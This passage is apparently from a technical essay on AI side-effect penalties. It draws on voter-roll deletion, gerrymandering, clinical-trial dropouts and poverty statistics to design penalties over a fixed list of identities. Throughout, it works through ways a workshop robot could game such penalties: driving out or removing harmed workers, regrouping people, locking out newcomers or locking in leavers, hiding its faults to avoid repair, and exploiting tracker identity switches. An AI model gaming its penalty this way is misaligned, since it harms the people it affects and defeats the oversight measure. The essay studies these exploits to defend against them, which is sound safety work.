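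In this model, people's freedom to leave makes bad policies more attractive to the mayor, although economists have usually argued that it restrains local governments. A long planning horizon also makes such policies more attractive. The workshop robot likewise drove out the worst-hit worker only if it planned for at least thirteen trips. The mayor's supporters can lose as well, because Irish wages may fall when English workers leave. The mayor still gains, since Glaeser and Shleifer assume that he wants votes and not a rich city. They expect a weaker effect when politicians care about both.

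The evidence from Boston fits the model but does not isolate the effect. Curley built playgrounds and bathhouses in Irish neighbourhoods while the cobblestones of wealthy Beacon Hill fell apart. Between 1910 and 1950, Boston's population grew by 19.5 per cent, compared with 39.3 per cent for Massachusetts and 63.9 per cent for the United States. It grew more slowly than any other American city that had more than 300,000 people in 1910. But streetcars and then cars were drawing richer residents to the suburbs anyway, and Boston was small enough that moving out was easy.

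Curley's election results are mixed too. He won four mayoral elections and lost at least five, with most of the losses late in his career. The old Protestant elite last won the mayoralty in 1925, so the men who beat Curley after that did not belong to it. The model would predict this if driving out one group leaves the mayor facing challengers from his own.

It is also hard to establish what caused Detroit's electorate to change. Coleman Young won the 1973 election by four points to become the city's first black mayor. Between 1970 and 1990, the black share of the population rose from 43.7 to 75.7 per cent, and Young beat his last white opponent by 32 points. Glaeser and Shleifer write that they cannot be sure he meant to drive white residents out. Metro Times (2016), a Detroit newspaper, dates the start of white flight to the 1940s, decades before he took office. Intent is clearer in Zimbabwe,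 where Robert Mugabe publicly told white opponents to leave.

*Do Elections Affect Immigration?* (Schmutz and Verdugo, 2023) offers stronger evidence that an election can change who lives in a town. It uses three decades of data from 829 French municipalities to compare towns where a left-wing candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost, which should be alike in most other ways. Six years after the election, the immigrant share of the population had grown by 1.5 percentage points more in towns where the left had won than in those where the right had. After twelve years, the gap was 3 points. Much of it came from public housing, where mayors can influence both construction and admissions.

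Immigrants in France mostly favour the left, so a left-wing mayor who attracts them may gain supporters, much as the robot can lower a mean by bringing in workers it does not disturb. The immediate gain in votes was limited because non-European immigrants accounted for the increase in immigrants, and half of them could not vote. In towns that already had many immigrants, a narrow left-wing win gave the left a 10-point advantage at the next election, though Schmutz and Verdugo call these estimates imprecise.

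The French result may also depend on mayors' power over housing. An earlier version of the study, *Do Politicians Shape the Electorate?* (Schmutz and Verdugo, 2020), cites Ferreira and Gyourko, who found no systematic difference between the policies of Democratic and Republican mayors in the United States.

People may also leave without any mayor wanting them to. Bellodi, Docquier and colleagues (2024) found in *Digging up Trenches* that after a populist narrowly won an Italian mayoral election, the town's net inflow of Italian citizens fell by 35 to 50 people a year, with a stronger effect among graduates. Populists may become harder to defeat if their opponents move away, but the study measured migration, not this advantage.

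### Striking voters off the roll

An official who controls the electoral roll can remove opposing voters without waiting for them to move away. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1987) formalises this as the problem of control by deleting voters. The official knows every voter's preferences and must determine whether deleting at most K voters can make a favourite candidate the only winner.

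Under plurality voting, the candidate with the most first choices wins. Suppose 22 people vote, and the official wants C to win.

| Who votes | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Everyone except five deleted voters | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | C |
| First committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | C |
| Second committee | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | D |

The official has to delete n + 1 supporters of each rival who is n votes ahead of C, where n is 0 for a tie. A is two votes ahead and B is one ahead, so the official needs 3 + 2 = 5 deletions. C then wins with 5 of the remaining 17 votes. A computer can work this out in time proportional to the number of voters.

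The last two rows show a different method, control by partitioning voters. The official divides the voters into two committees without deleting anyone, and each committee nominates its plurality winner. Everyone then chooses between the nominees. If A's and B's supporters prefer C to D, C wins the final by 18 votes to 4. Finding a suitable division is also easy under plurality.

Both problems are hard under Condorcet voting, where the winner has to beat every other candidate head to head. Suppose C ties with each of 60 rivals. Sixty of the voters each prefer three of the rivals to everyone else and have no preference among the rest. Deleting one of these voters puts C ahead of that voter's three favourites. To put C ahead of all 60 rivals with only 20 deletions, the official has to find 20 of these voters, no two of whom share a favourite, and there are about 4 quadrillion ways to choose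 20 people from 60.

*Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* (2014) includes a summary of results for several voting rules. "Hard" in the title means NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

| Voting rule | Deleting voters to make a favourite win | Deleting voters to make a candidate lose |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | easy | easy |
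| Condorcet | hard | easy |
| Approval (voters approve any number of candidates) | hard | easy |
| Bucklin (lower choices count until someone has a majority) | hard | easy |
| Borda (points by rank) | easy with three candidates | easy |
| Maximin (best worst result head to head) | hard | hard |

According to Schnoor (2016), who studied voting rules that award points by rank, making a favourite win is easy when each voter approves exactly one or two candidates but hard when each approves three.

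### Why hardness is weak protection

A side-effect penalty usually lacks the interactions that make Condorcet elections hard to control. When the penalty is a sum over workers, the robot can decide about each worker separately, just as the official can judge each vote separately in a plurality election.

Interactions return if people leave together, for example because they share a car. In *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (2017), Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues studied plurality elections in which deleting one voter also deletes others tied to that voter. Making a preferred candidate win can then be NP-hard even if no voter is tied to more than two others.

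However, NP-hardness only describes how the worst cases grow. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not indicate how often hard cases occur, and that any problem with a fixed size limit is technically easy. With twenty workers, there are about a million possible sets to remove, and a computer can check them all.

*Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012) reports experiments on the related NP-hard problem of making a chosen candidate win a plurality election by deleting other candidates. With randomly generated votes, up to 16 candidates and up to 128 voters, a program always found a solution or showed that none existed. With 32 candidates, it ran out of time in about half to three quarters of the elections but found a solution in all the others.

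The acting agent does not need the best deletion either, since any removal that raises its total score will do.

### Redrawing the groups

Politicians who draw electoral districts can win more seats with the same number of votes. An acting agent can exploit an impact penalty in the same way if the penalty counts groups instead of people.

Suppose nine people work in three rooms, three to a room, and a robot's penalty is the number of rooms where most workers suffer harm. The robot has harmed five of the nine.

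| Harmed workers in each room | Rooms with a harmed majority | Highest share harmed in any room | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The robot can turn the first arrangement into the second and halve its penalty by getting two workers to swap rooms. The swap makes nobody better off, and everyone remains in the counted set. If the robot had harmed only three workers, it could reduce the penalty to 0 by spreading them across the rooms. With 101 workers in each room, it could harm 50 in every room without any penalty.

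A designer might respond by basing the penalty on the room with the highest share of harmed workers. The incentive then reverses, and the robot can lower its penalty by spreading the harmed workers out, which reduces the highest share from 1 to 2/3. Averaging the three rooms' shares gives 5/9 in both arrangements, but only because the rooms are the same size. If the robot could put two unharmed workers in rooms of their own and the other seven together, the average would fall from 5/9 to (0 + 0 + 5/7)/3, or about 0.24.

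Fixing the groups in advance prevents these moves, but the robot can still choose whom to harm. Suppose each room holds three people and the penalty counts the rooms where a majority has been harmed. Once the robot has harmed two people in a room, it can harm the third, and one person in each of the other rooms, without increasing the penalty. A plain sum of individual losses avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on how people are grouped and it rises with every additional loss.

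### Defences that voters have

Voters can resist attempts to shape the electorate. Boston's Protestant elite worked to keep Curley out of office, and voters elsewhere can back the strongest challenger or go to court over the roll or the district map. Rival candidates also have a reason to expose a manipulated roll. Nobody has a similar role in policing a penalty term. A worker whom the robot stops counting may not know that it counts anyone, and complaining about the noise will not get him counted again unless somebody checks the software.

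Bartholdi and colleagues assume that the official knows everyone's preferences and that voters never vote tactically. They say these assumptions are not meant to be realistic. The assumptions fit a penalty better than an election, because the software calculates each loss and the affected people cannot change their entries in response. Easy deletion may therefore be a more serious problem for a penalty than for a real election.

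Some electoral safeguards can still apply to an impact penalty. Many democracies leave the electoral roll to officials who are not candidates, and some leave district boundaries to independent commissions. In the workshop, a program outside the robot's control could likewise decide which agents count and how to group them, as long as nobody selects or trains that program based on how well the robot scores.

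Glaeser and Shleifer suggest other institutions that might weaken the Curley effect, including term limits and decisions by wider electorates. For the robot, a wider electorate would mean counting everyone in the building, so that a worker who moves to the next room stays in the set. Glaeser and Shleifer conjecture that New York's mayors did not copy Curley for a similar reason. New York covered 303 square miles to Boston's 48, so it was harder to move out of the city and keep a job there.

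Term limits correspond to a shorter planning horizon, which takes away the robot's reason to drive a worker out. But a robot that considers only its next trip also ignores any harm to workers that appears later, such as gradual hearing loss.

Voters removed from a roll can often appeal. Similarly, a designer could require a person to approve each deletion from the set of agents the penalty counts. That would stop the robot from marking a worker as absent while he is still at his bench. But if the noise has already driven him out, the record of his absence is accurate, and the person checking it may well approve the deletion.

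## Penalties over a fixed list of persistent identities

A person who approves deletions from the counted set may approve the wrong ones. A designer can avoid this risk by never deleting anyone. The penalty then covers a fixed list of people, and a worker who dies, quits or disappears stays in the calculation with a default loss that the designer chose beforehand.

### The procedure

1. Before the robot starts work, the designer gives every affected agent a permanent identity and puts it on the list.
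2. At each step, the software looks for everyone on the list, inside the workshop and outside it.
3. For each person it finds, it compares how well off they are with how well off they would be in the baseline, and enters the difference as their loss.
4. For each person who has died or whom it cannot find, it enters the default loss, D.
5. It combines all the entries with the aggregation rule, such as the sum, the mean or the maximum.

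The default loss applies only when the software cannot work out the real one. If the robot asks a worker to step outside while it runs a deafening machine, and his badge shows that he is in the yard, the software records his actual loss, a minute of his time. The robot can therefore still ask people to leave for their own good.

An agent must keep the same identity when its place, appearance or category changes. If the tracker gives a returning worker a new number, his old number stays missing, and the robot's penalty still includes the default loss for him. If the robot can get the tracker to match somebody else to a missing worker's number, the penalty no longer includes that loss, although the worker is still gone.

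The procedure fits a general formula that Krakovna and colleagues give for side-effect penalties:

Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

Here x ranges over "sources of value", Vₓ(b) and Vₓ(s) are the values of the baseline state and the present state according to x, wₓ is a weight, and f converts each difference into a penalty. Relative reachability has one source for each state of the world, while a fixed list has one for each person. If f ignores improvements, the robot is not penalized for making a worker better off, and it cannot use one worker's gain to cancel another's loss.

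The planning method of Klassen and colleagues already comes close to penalizing harm over a fixed list of identities. It counts every agent whose goal has become unreachable, and an animal that is gone cannot reach its goal.

### What the default loss guarantees

Suppose D is at least as large as the largest loss anyone on the list could suffer. Compare any plan that harms people with the same plan after the robot has first removed some of them. Each removed person's entry changes from ℓⱼ to D, so it cannot fall. The number of entries is fixed, so if everyone else's entry stays the same, the sum, mean and maximum cannot fall either. Removing people therefore never makes the penalty lower than harming them without removal would, and the robot also loses whatever effort or resources the removal takes.

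The largest loss in the example of the three workers and the detour was 8. A default loss of 10 changes the totals as follows.

| Plan | Cost to robot | Penalty with fixed list | Total with fixed list | Total with current set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, everyone present | 0 | 12 | −2 | −2 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Short route, worst-hit worker removed | 1 | 14 | −5 | 5 |
| Short route, worst-hit and one other removed | 2 | 22 | −14 | 6 |
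| Short route, all three removed | 3 | 30 | −23 | 7 |

The detour now scores highest. The mean, with a weight of 3, gives the same totals as the sum because the list always has three entries. Under the maximum, with a weight of 1.5, removing one worker scores −6 and removing all three scores −8. The second and third removals add nothing to the penalty because the first has already raised the maximum to 10, so a robot that had lost one worker would have little reason to keep the others.

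A default loss just above 1 would also have made the robot choose the detour here, but only because the detour lowers the score so little. Suppose the task is worth 20 points and the detour takes off 13. With a default loss of 5, removing the worst-hit worker scores 20 − 1 − 9 = 10, compared with 8 for leaving everyone in place and 7 for the detour. With a default loss of 10, removal scores 5, so the robot leaves him where he is. A designer who doesn't know which routes the robot will find has to base the default on the largest possible loss.

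That requires an upper limit on losses, which the designer can impose by capping every entry at D. Harm beyond the cap then adds nothing to the robot's penalty, and neither does further harm to a missing person, whose entry is already D by default. If the robot has shut a worker in a storeroom where the software cannot find him, leaving him there without water does not increase the penalty. A high default loss combined with a serious effort to find people is safer than a low cap.

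The proof also assumed that removing one person leaves everyone else's loss unchanged. Suppose the two lightly hit workers lose 2 points each only because the robot has to pass them on its way to the worst-hit worker. Removing him changes the entries from 8, 2 and 2 to 10, 0 and 0, so the sum falls from 12 to 10. To prevent this under the sum, the default loss must be at least the total loss that removing one person could eliminate, which is 12 here.

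Removal can still raise the robot's score if it adds more to the task reward than to the penalty. If the worst-hit worker's bench blocks a doorway, and the robot could gain another 20 points once he is gone, removing him scores 15 and the detour scores 4. Doubling the penalty's weight makes the robot take the detour in this case if the penalty uses the fixed list, because removal then scores 1 and the detour still scores 4. No increase in weight could do this with a current set. For any fixed weight, though, a large enough reward makes removal worthwhile, as with every penalty that the agent can trade against its task.

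### Who goes on the list

A designer can take the names from the starting state, from the inaction baseline, or from a running list that the software adds people to but never deletes them from. The table shows the penalty under each list for a worker who is no longer there, if the software assigns the default loss to every missing name.

| What happened | Starting state | Inaction baseline | Running list |
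|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drove out a worker who was there at the start | D | D | D |
| A worker went home, as he would have done anyway | D | 0 | D |
| A worker arrived later, and the robot drove him out | 0 | D | D |
| A technician came only to repair the robot, which drove her out | 0 | 0 | D |

The starting state is the easiest to record, but using it protects nobody who arrives later. It also penalizes the robot for departures it did not cause, which leads the robot to interfere.

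A list from the inaction baseline contains whoever would be in the workshop at that moment if the robot had done nothing. The list changes over time, but the robot cannot influence it, because it depends only on a world in which the robot stayed idle. The software has to work out who those people would be. Krakovna and colleagues supplied a perfect model of the environment for this in their experiments, but no real workshop has one. Lindner and colleagues add that many real environments are chaotic, so a small disturbance can lead to a very different later state. An idle robot and a busy one would probably meet the same workers over one shift, but over several decades in a city, the two worlds might contain different children.

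The inaction baseline also fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. A list of those who would survive the agent's inaction might leave out the passengers. If the robot saves a worker's life by catching a falling shelf, the worker is dead in the baseline and so is not on the list. The penalty would neither reward nor punish the robot for killing him afterwards.

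A list drawn from the stepwise inaction baseline is not fixed at all, because a removed worker is missing from the next baseline.

The running list covers the most people and needs no simulation to decide who is on it. A designer can combine it with the inaction baseline by keeping every name and waiving the default loss for anyone who would also have been missing had the AI done nothing. This requires a simulation, but an error in it affects only the size of a penalty and doesn't remove anyone from the list. Both the running list and the starting-state list also create incentives concerning newcomers and people who want to leave.

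### Charging once or at every step

The guarantee covers penalties compared at a single moment. It can fail over many steps because the baseline determines how often the robot is penalized for each act.

Suppose the robot's work makes a worker lose 1 point at every step, for as long as he is there. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties add up to

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

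Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot is penalized for a removal only at the step in which it happens. With a default loss of 10, which is ten times the largest loss at any one step, removing the worker still brings a penalty of only 10, far less than the 100 for harming the worker. To remove the incentive, a one-off default loss must be at least ℓ / (1 − γ), where ℓ is the largest loss per step and γ is the discount factor. That is 100 here, and 1,000 if γ is 0.999. If the task never ends and there is no discounting, no finite default is large enough.

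A designer can instead apply the default loss at every step while the worker is missing. This works with both the starting-state baseline and the inaction baseline, because the worker is present in both at every step. A default loss of 1 per step then adds up to 100 over 100 steps, the same as the harm.

Another solution uses rollouts, the two imagined futures with an idle robot that Krakovna and colleagues compare to catch delayed effects. The software works out a rollout value for each future:

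(1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · Vₓ(state after k idle steps)

The factor 1 − γ turns the sum into a weighted average over future steps. A one-step disturbance that makes the worker lose 1 point lowers this average by only 0.01, while permanent removal, with a default loss of 1 per step, lowers it by 1. The first penalty recurs at every step and the second does not, so both total 1 in the long run. These totals, like those in the table below, come from the formulas, not from experiments.

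| Method | Default loss | Total for disturbing the worker at every step | Total for removing him at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline without rollouts | 10, once | 100 | 10 |
| Stepwise baseline without rollouts | 100, once | 100 | 100 |
| Starting state or inaction baseline | 1 at every step | 100 | 100 |
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | 1 at every imagined step | 1 | 1 |

The last method works only if the software looks far ahead. If it looks just ten steps ahead to save computing time, the penalty for removal falls to about 0.1 while the total penalty for disturbing the worker stays at 1, so removal again carries only about a tenth of the penalty.

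The methods also differ when a removal is reversible. If the robot locks a worker out, the stepwise baseline with rollouts immediately penalizes it for his permanent absence, because an idle robot would never unlock the door. Letting him back in doesn't reduce that penalty, just as closing the front door didn't in the earlier example of the vase and the wind. If the penalty is instead applied at every step he is absent, the robot avoids further penalties once he returns. A per-step penalty is also less sensitive to a faulty camera. If the tracker loses a worker for three steps, the penalty is about 3 points instead of 100.

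But a penalty applied at every step does little to deter harm near the end of the robot's task. If the robot removes a worker at the last step, it receives a penalty of only 1 point, although he may be gone permanently. The designer can fix this by adding a final penalty of up to 100 points for everyone still missing when the task ends.

### Clinical trials

In randomised medical trials, some patients stop taking the treatment or stop turning up, and those who stay are often healthier or better organised. Under the intention-to-treat principle, researchers analyse every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever the patient did afterwards.

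The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial in men who had survived a heart attack, showed why it matters to count everyone assigned to a group. Among the men assigned to the drug clofibrate, about 15 per cent of those who took most of their capsules died within five years, compared with 25 per cent of those who took fewer. The placebo group, whose capsules contained no active drug, had a similar gap, at 15 and 28 per cent, so a researcher who looked only at the drug group could have mistaken the gap for a benefit of the drug. When everyone was counted, about 20 per cent of the drug group and 21 per cent of the placebo group had died.

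Keeping a name on the list does not supply the missing result. Trials of methods for giving up smoking often count people they cannot reach as still smoking, which amounts to assigning them a default loss. Suppose 100 people enrol, the researchers can reach 60, and 30 of those have quit. The success rate is 50 per cent among those reached but 30 per cent among everyone who enrolled, and using the second figure prevents a clinic from raising its success rate by losing touch with people who still smoke.

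In a trial, this default can make one treatment look better than another when it is not. Suppose 30 per cent of people quit in both groups, but researchers lose touch with 10 of 100 people in the first group and 40 of 100 in the second. If the people lost are no different from the rest but are counted as failures, the recorded success rates are 27 and 18 per cent. Researchers need an accurate comparison, so a default that is too harsh can be as bad as one that is too lenient. A designer who wants to discourage removal can set the default too harsh, within limits, because the penalty does not have to estimate how the missing person is doing.

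### Counting the dead in poverty statistics

Poverty statistics usually cover only the living, so the death of a poor person lowers the poverty rate. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, proposed correcting this with a "relevant set" that includes people who have died too early. The statistician chooses a normal lifespan, such as 80 years, and counts everyone who would still be alive if they had lived that long.

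Suppose a society always has one rich person and one poor person, and a new person replaces each of them at death. The rich live for 80 years and the poor for 40. An ordinary count gives a poverty rate of 50 per cent. The relevant set also includes the last poor person to die, who would still be alive if they had lived to 80, so the rate is two out of three, or 67 per cent.

Each dead person then needs an imaginary income, which serves as the default loss. Their death leaves measured poverty unchanged if this income equals what they had when alive, and raises measured poverty if it is lower. In one of Kanbur and Mukherjee's examples, a normal life is 100 years, poor people have an income exactly at the poverty line while they live, and the dead have an income of zero. In one population, 20 per cent of people are poor and live for 50 years. In another, 15 per cent are poor and live for 30.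 The corrected measure is 20% · (1 − 50/100) = 10 per cent for the first and 15% · (1 − 30/100) = 10.5 per cent for the second, so the population with the smaller share of poor people ranks as more deprived. The ranking can depend on the length of normal life the statistician chooses.

Kanbur and Mukherjee tentatively suggest assigning emigrants an imaginary income equal to the poverty line, so that they add nothing to measured poverty after they leave. This is reasonable for people who move away for their own reasons. But a penalty that counted zero loss for everyone who left the workshop would bring back the incentive to drive workers out.

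*Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox* (Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2012) examines which imaginary incomes for the dead poor remove the paradox. If these incomes are above the poverty line, the paradox remains, because the dead are on the list but don't count as poor. An impact penalty has a similar problem if its default loss is too low.

They also applied the correction to Belgians aged 60 and over. To estimate how many people were missing, they enlarged each income group to the size it would have been if its members had lived as long as the richest people in Flanders. The poverty gap in the table is the average shortfall below the poverty line, as a percentage of that line, with everyone above it counted as zero.

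| Income given to the missing | Poverty line | Poverty rate | Poverty gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people not counted | €10,236 | 20.8% | 4.2% |
| Their past income | €10,236 | 21.7% | 4.4% |
| Their past income | €10,109 | 20.5% | 4.2% |
| €284 a year | €10,236 | 29.0% | 13.9% |
| €284 a year | €10,031 | 27.3% | 13.6% |

The figure of €284 is an estimate of the income at which a person would be indifferent between living another year and being dead. Putting the missing back on the list with their past income raised the poverty rate by about one point, and lowering that income to €284 raised it by another seven. The income assigned to missing people therefore mattered far more than the decision to count them, especially for the poverty gap, which resembles a sum of losses in that it depends on how poor each person is.

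In two of the rows, Lefebvre and colleagues recalculated the poverty line, set at 60 per cent of the median income. Adding the missing people lowered the median because poor people were over-represented among them, and when the calculation used past incomes, the correction disappeared. A penalty could fail in the same way if its baseline were the average welfare of everyone on the list, because each missing person would lower the baseline for everyone else.

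The Belgian figures are rough because no life tables by income existed, so the economists derived them from tables by education. The result for €284 also depends on an assumption about how people value their lives.

Past income would be a poor guide to the robot's default loss. Using it corresponds to entering a missing worker's last recorded loss, which would be 0 for all three workers if the robot removed them before starting the noisy trip. The robot would then score 7, as it did with the current set. *Missing poor and income mobility* (Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthière, 2019), by the same economists, instead accounts for how incomes would probably have changed if people had lived. The equivalent for the robot is to predict what a missing worker would have lost had he stayed, which works only if the prediction includes the noise of the trip.

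Some evidence suggests that these deaths affect official figures. *Missing Poor in the U.S.* (Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2019) compares American states by the ratio between the life expectancies of the richest and poorest quarters of the population. A 1 per cent increase in this ratio lowered the poverty rate among people aged 65 and over by 9 per cent. Correcting for the effect raised states' poverty rates by 1 to 3 percentage points and moved Massachusetts from above Maryland to below it.

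Poverty can itself widen the gap in life expectancy, so the economists used only the differences in that gap that air pollution could explain. In a later version, Lefebvre and colleagues used temperature instead, and the estimated effect grew to 16 per cent. In both versions, a wider gap lowers measured poverty, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Worldwide, Baland and Decerf estimate that leaving out early deaths understated total deprivation in 2014 by at least 30 per cent.

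The choice of measure can also change which policy looks better. Lefebvre and colleagues describe a government that can give money to the elderly poor or offer free health care to people on low incomes. The payments look better under the ordinary poverty rate, because health care keeps more poor people alive to be counted. Health care can look better under the corrected rate, which falls with each early death prevented.

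## Where a fixed list fails and what can supplement it

With a fixed list and a high enough default loss, the robot gains nothing by dropping people from the count. But the list can give the robot reasons to keep new people out, stop others from leaving and watch everyone while they are there. It also depends on software that can tell people apart, and software that uses only cameras does this imperfectly.

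### Newcomers

Suppose a new worker starts on Monday, and the robot's short route will disturb him by 2 points on each of ten trips. A list fixed at the starting state would leave him unprotected. With a running list, these disturbances would add 20 points to the penalty once he is listed. The robot can avoid this by locking the door before he arrives, which loses the robot only 1 point.

The closest experiment, *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), did not involve people. It trained agents to build or clear patterns of living cells on a board governed by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Some boards contained spawners, which keep producing new living cells at random. The penalty subtracted a fixed amount from the agent's reward for every cell that differed from its starting state, and returned it if the agent restored the cell.

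The table shows the results for clearing patterns on boards with spawners, averaged over 100 boards that each agent played ten times. Green patterns were there from the start, and the spawners produced the yellow ones. The last two columns measure how much each kind differed from what would have happened without the agent. For the yellow patterns, random variation alone gives a score of about 0.1.

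| Penalty per changed cell | Task completed | Change to green patterns | Change to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The two middle penalties protected the original patterns somewhat but led the agent to destroy the new ones, which brought the board closer to its starting state. Wainwright and Eckersley add that in an otherwise empty region, such an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them create anything. With the highest penalty, the agent did hardly any of its task. When the task was to build patterns, the yellow score stayed near 0.1 up to a penalty of 1 and reached only 0.27 at 1.5.

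The experiment is evidence that a trained agent can learn to get rid of arrivals when they raise its penalty, but it does not show that an agent would do this to people. The yellow patterns are not agents and have no interests, and SafeLife 1.0 has no tasks with several agents. The penalty also counted every change on the board, while a penalty based on a list of people would count only what happens to them.

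The best available fix is to combine the running list with the names from the inaction baseline. The new worker is then on the list from Monday whether or not the robot lets him in, and the robot incurs the default loss if it locks him out. The combined list does not cover a technician who would come only to repair the robot. The robot could keep her off the list by hiding its faults, so somebody else should decide when it needs a repair.

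### People who want to leave

Suppose the software loses track of a worker whenever he goes home, and then records a default loss of 10 for him. Locking him in takes 1 point from the robot and 4 from the worker. That total of 5 is less than 10, so the robot does better by locking him in. Raising the default loss strengthens this incentive. But to deter removal, the default loss must be at least as large as any loss the worker could suffer, including the loss from being locked in.

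This is a case of interference, which some researchers call clinginess. In the sushi gridworld of Krakovna and colleagues, the conveyor belt moves one square after each action, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal. The agent needs the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish, so taking it doesn't help the agent reach the goal sooner. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is taking the dish, agents without a penalty scored 0.8. Agents penalised by relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 with a starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline.

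*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for whether an agent has an incentive to interfere. The test sets the task reward to zero, leaving only the side-effect term. If any policy then scores higher than the default policy (for example, doing nothing), the agent has an incentive to interfere.

In the workshop, with names from the starting state, doing nothing scores −10 when the worker goes home and locking him in scores −5, so the robot has an incentive to lock him in. With the inaction baseline, his departure adds nothing to the penalty because he would have gone home anyway, so doing nothing scores 0 and locking him in still scores −5.

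In the 2020 experiments, agents received an extra reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks, some of which required the sushi. When agents calculated this reward exactly, they took the sushi once per episode without a baseline policy and never with one. When they estimated it with a neural network, they took the sushi an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline policy and 0.05 times with one.

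The proof that the baseline policy removes the incentive covers only worlds without chance events. Suppose a worker goes home early on one day in ten, for reasons unrelated to the robot, and his presence counts for 10 points. A baseline that averages over all days gives his presence a value of 9. On a day when he leaves early, the penalty is therefore 9, and the robot again gains by stopping him.

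To avoid this, the software would have to know whether he was going to leave on this particular day. A programmer can rerun a simulated day with the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues write that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. Language models do not yet offer an easy solution. According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), current ones perform poorly on formal questions about what an intervention would do or what would have happened otherwise.

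A designer could avoid the simulation by waiving the default loss whenever a worker decides for himself to leave. But the robot can influence that decision, for example by making the workshop unbearable. The robot gains by controlling other people's decisions if the penalty includes them, and by acting through those people if it doesn't.

The inaction baseline also fails to protect a worker whose life the robot has saved, as in the case of the falling shelf. The 2020 paper discusses a similar problem, in which an agent rescues the vase from the belt and then puts it back. It suggests rewarding every state in which the vase is intact instead of rewarding the rescue. The robot could likewise earn points for every step at which the rescued worker is alive.

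### Workers out of sight

A robot that incurs the default loss for everyone it cannot see has a reason to follow people around. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a worker has left for good, and that a worker who is still around is out of view at half of all checks. After n checks without seeing him, the probability that he is really gone is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 · 0.5ⁿ)

This is about 2 per cent after one missed check, 24 per cent after five and 91 per cent after ten. If the software enters the full default loss of 10 after one missed check, the robot can reduce its expected loss by following the worker. Following him adds a loss of 3, and the robot will find him 98 per cent of the time, so its expected loss falls from 10 to 3 + 0.02 · 10 = 3.2.

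The designer can instead multiply the default loss by the probability that the worker is gone. After one missed check, the penalty is 0.2. If the robot goes to look, there is a 98 per cent chance that the penalty becomes 0 and a 2 per cent chance that it becomes 10, so the expected penalty is still 0.2. Looking never lowers the expected penalty as long as the probabilities are accurate, so the robot has no reason to give up 3 points to look.

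The table gives the robot's expected loss after one missed check, if locking the worker out takes 1 point from the robot.

| What the robot does | Full default loss | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 10 | 0.2 |
| Follows him | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Locks him out, and the software knows | 11 | 11 |
| Locks him out without the software knowing | 11 | 1.2 |

The last row shows the weakness of this repair. If the software estimates the probability without knowing what the robot has done, the robot gains by removing people out of sight. The penalty rises as more checks fail, but a short task may end before then. The estimate must therefore use a record of the robot's actions that the robot cannot edit. The robot also has no reason to look for a worker who may be trapped, so a person should search for anyone missing too long.

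### Mistaken, copied and empty identities

The list only works if the software recognises the same person from one moment to the next. Researchers test this with multi-object tracking, in which a program numbers everyone in a video and has to keep each number with the right person. *HOTA* (2020) describes an identity switch as the tracker swapping two people's identities, or losing someone and then giving them a new identity. The measure IDF1 is roughly the percentage of appearances that the tracker assigns to the right identity, with deductions for missed and false detections.

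Three papers from 2026 report recent scores: *FC-Track* (2026), *GateMOT* (2026) and *Hypergraph-State Collaborative Reasoning for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026).

| Footage | IDF1 | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians (MOT17) | 82.8 | *FC-Track* |
| Dense crowds (MOT20) | 77.3 | *GateMOT* |
| Sports (SportsMOT) | 79.0 | *GateMOT* |
| Group dancing (DanceTrack) | 68.0 | *Hypergraph-State Collaborative Reasoning for Multi-Object Tracking* |
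| Bees (BEE24) | 64.5 | *GateMOT* |

*Beyond the Image Plane* (2026) explains that the dancers look alike, cross paths and block the camera's view of each other. Workers in identical overalls could be similarly hard to track.

The number of identity switches is a poor guide to how wrong a penalty would be. *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) reports between 770 and 2,383 switches for six standard trackers on the dancing videos. Adjusting one of them raised its switches from 1,936 to 1,995 but improved its IDF1, which, unlike the switch count, depends on how long each error lasts. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) notes that switching back to the right identity also counts as a switch.

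The penalty depends heavily on how long each error lasts. If the default loss is 1 per step, one identity that the tracker loses and never recovers adds 1,000 points over 1,000 steps, while twenty errors of three steps each add 60. *FC-Track* also warns that overall scores don't show how long a tracker stays on the wrong identity.

Nobody in these videos gained by confusing the tracker, but a robot might, for instance by removing a worker just as he crosses paths with someone who looks like him. Badges would help, but a badge left on a bench makes an absent worker look present. Comparing badges, cameras and door records can catch some of these errors, unless the robot can falsify all three.

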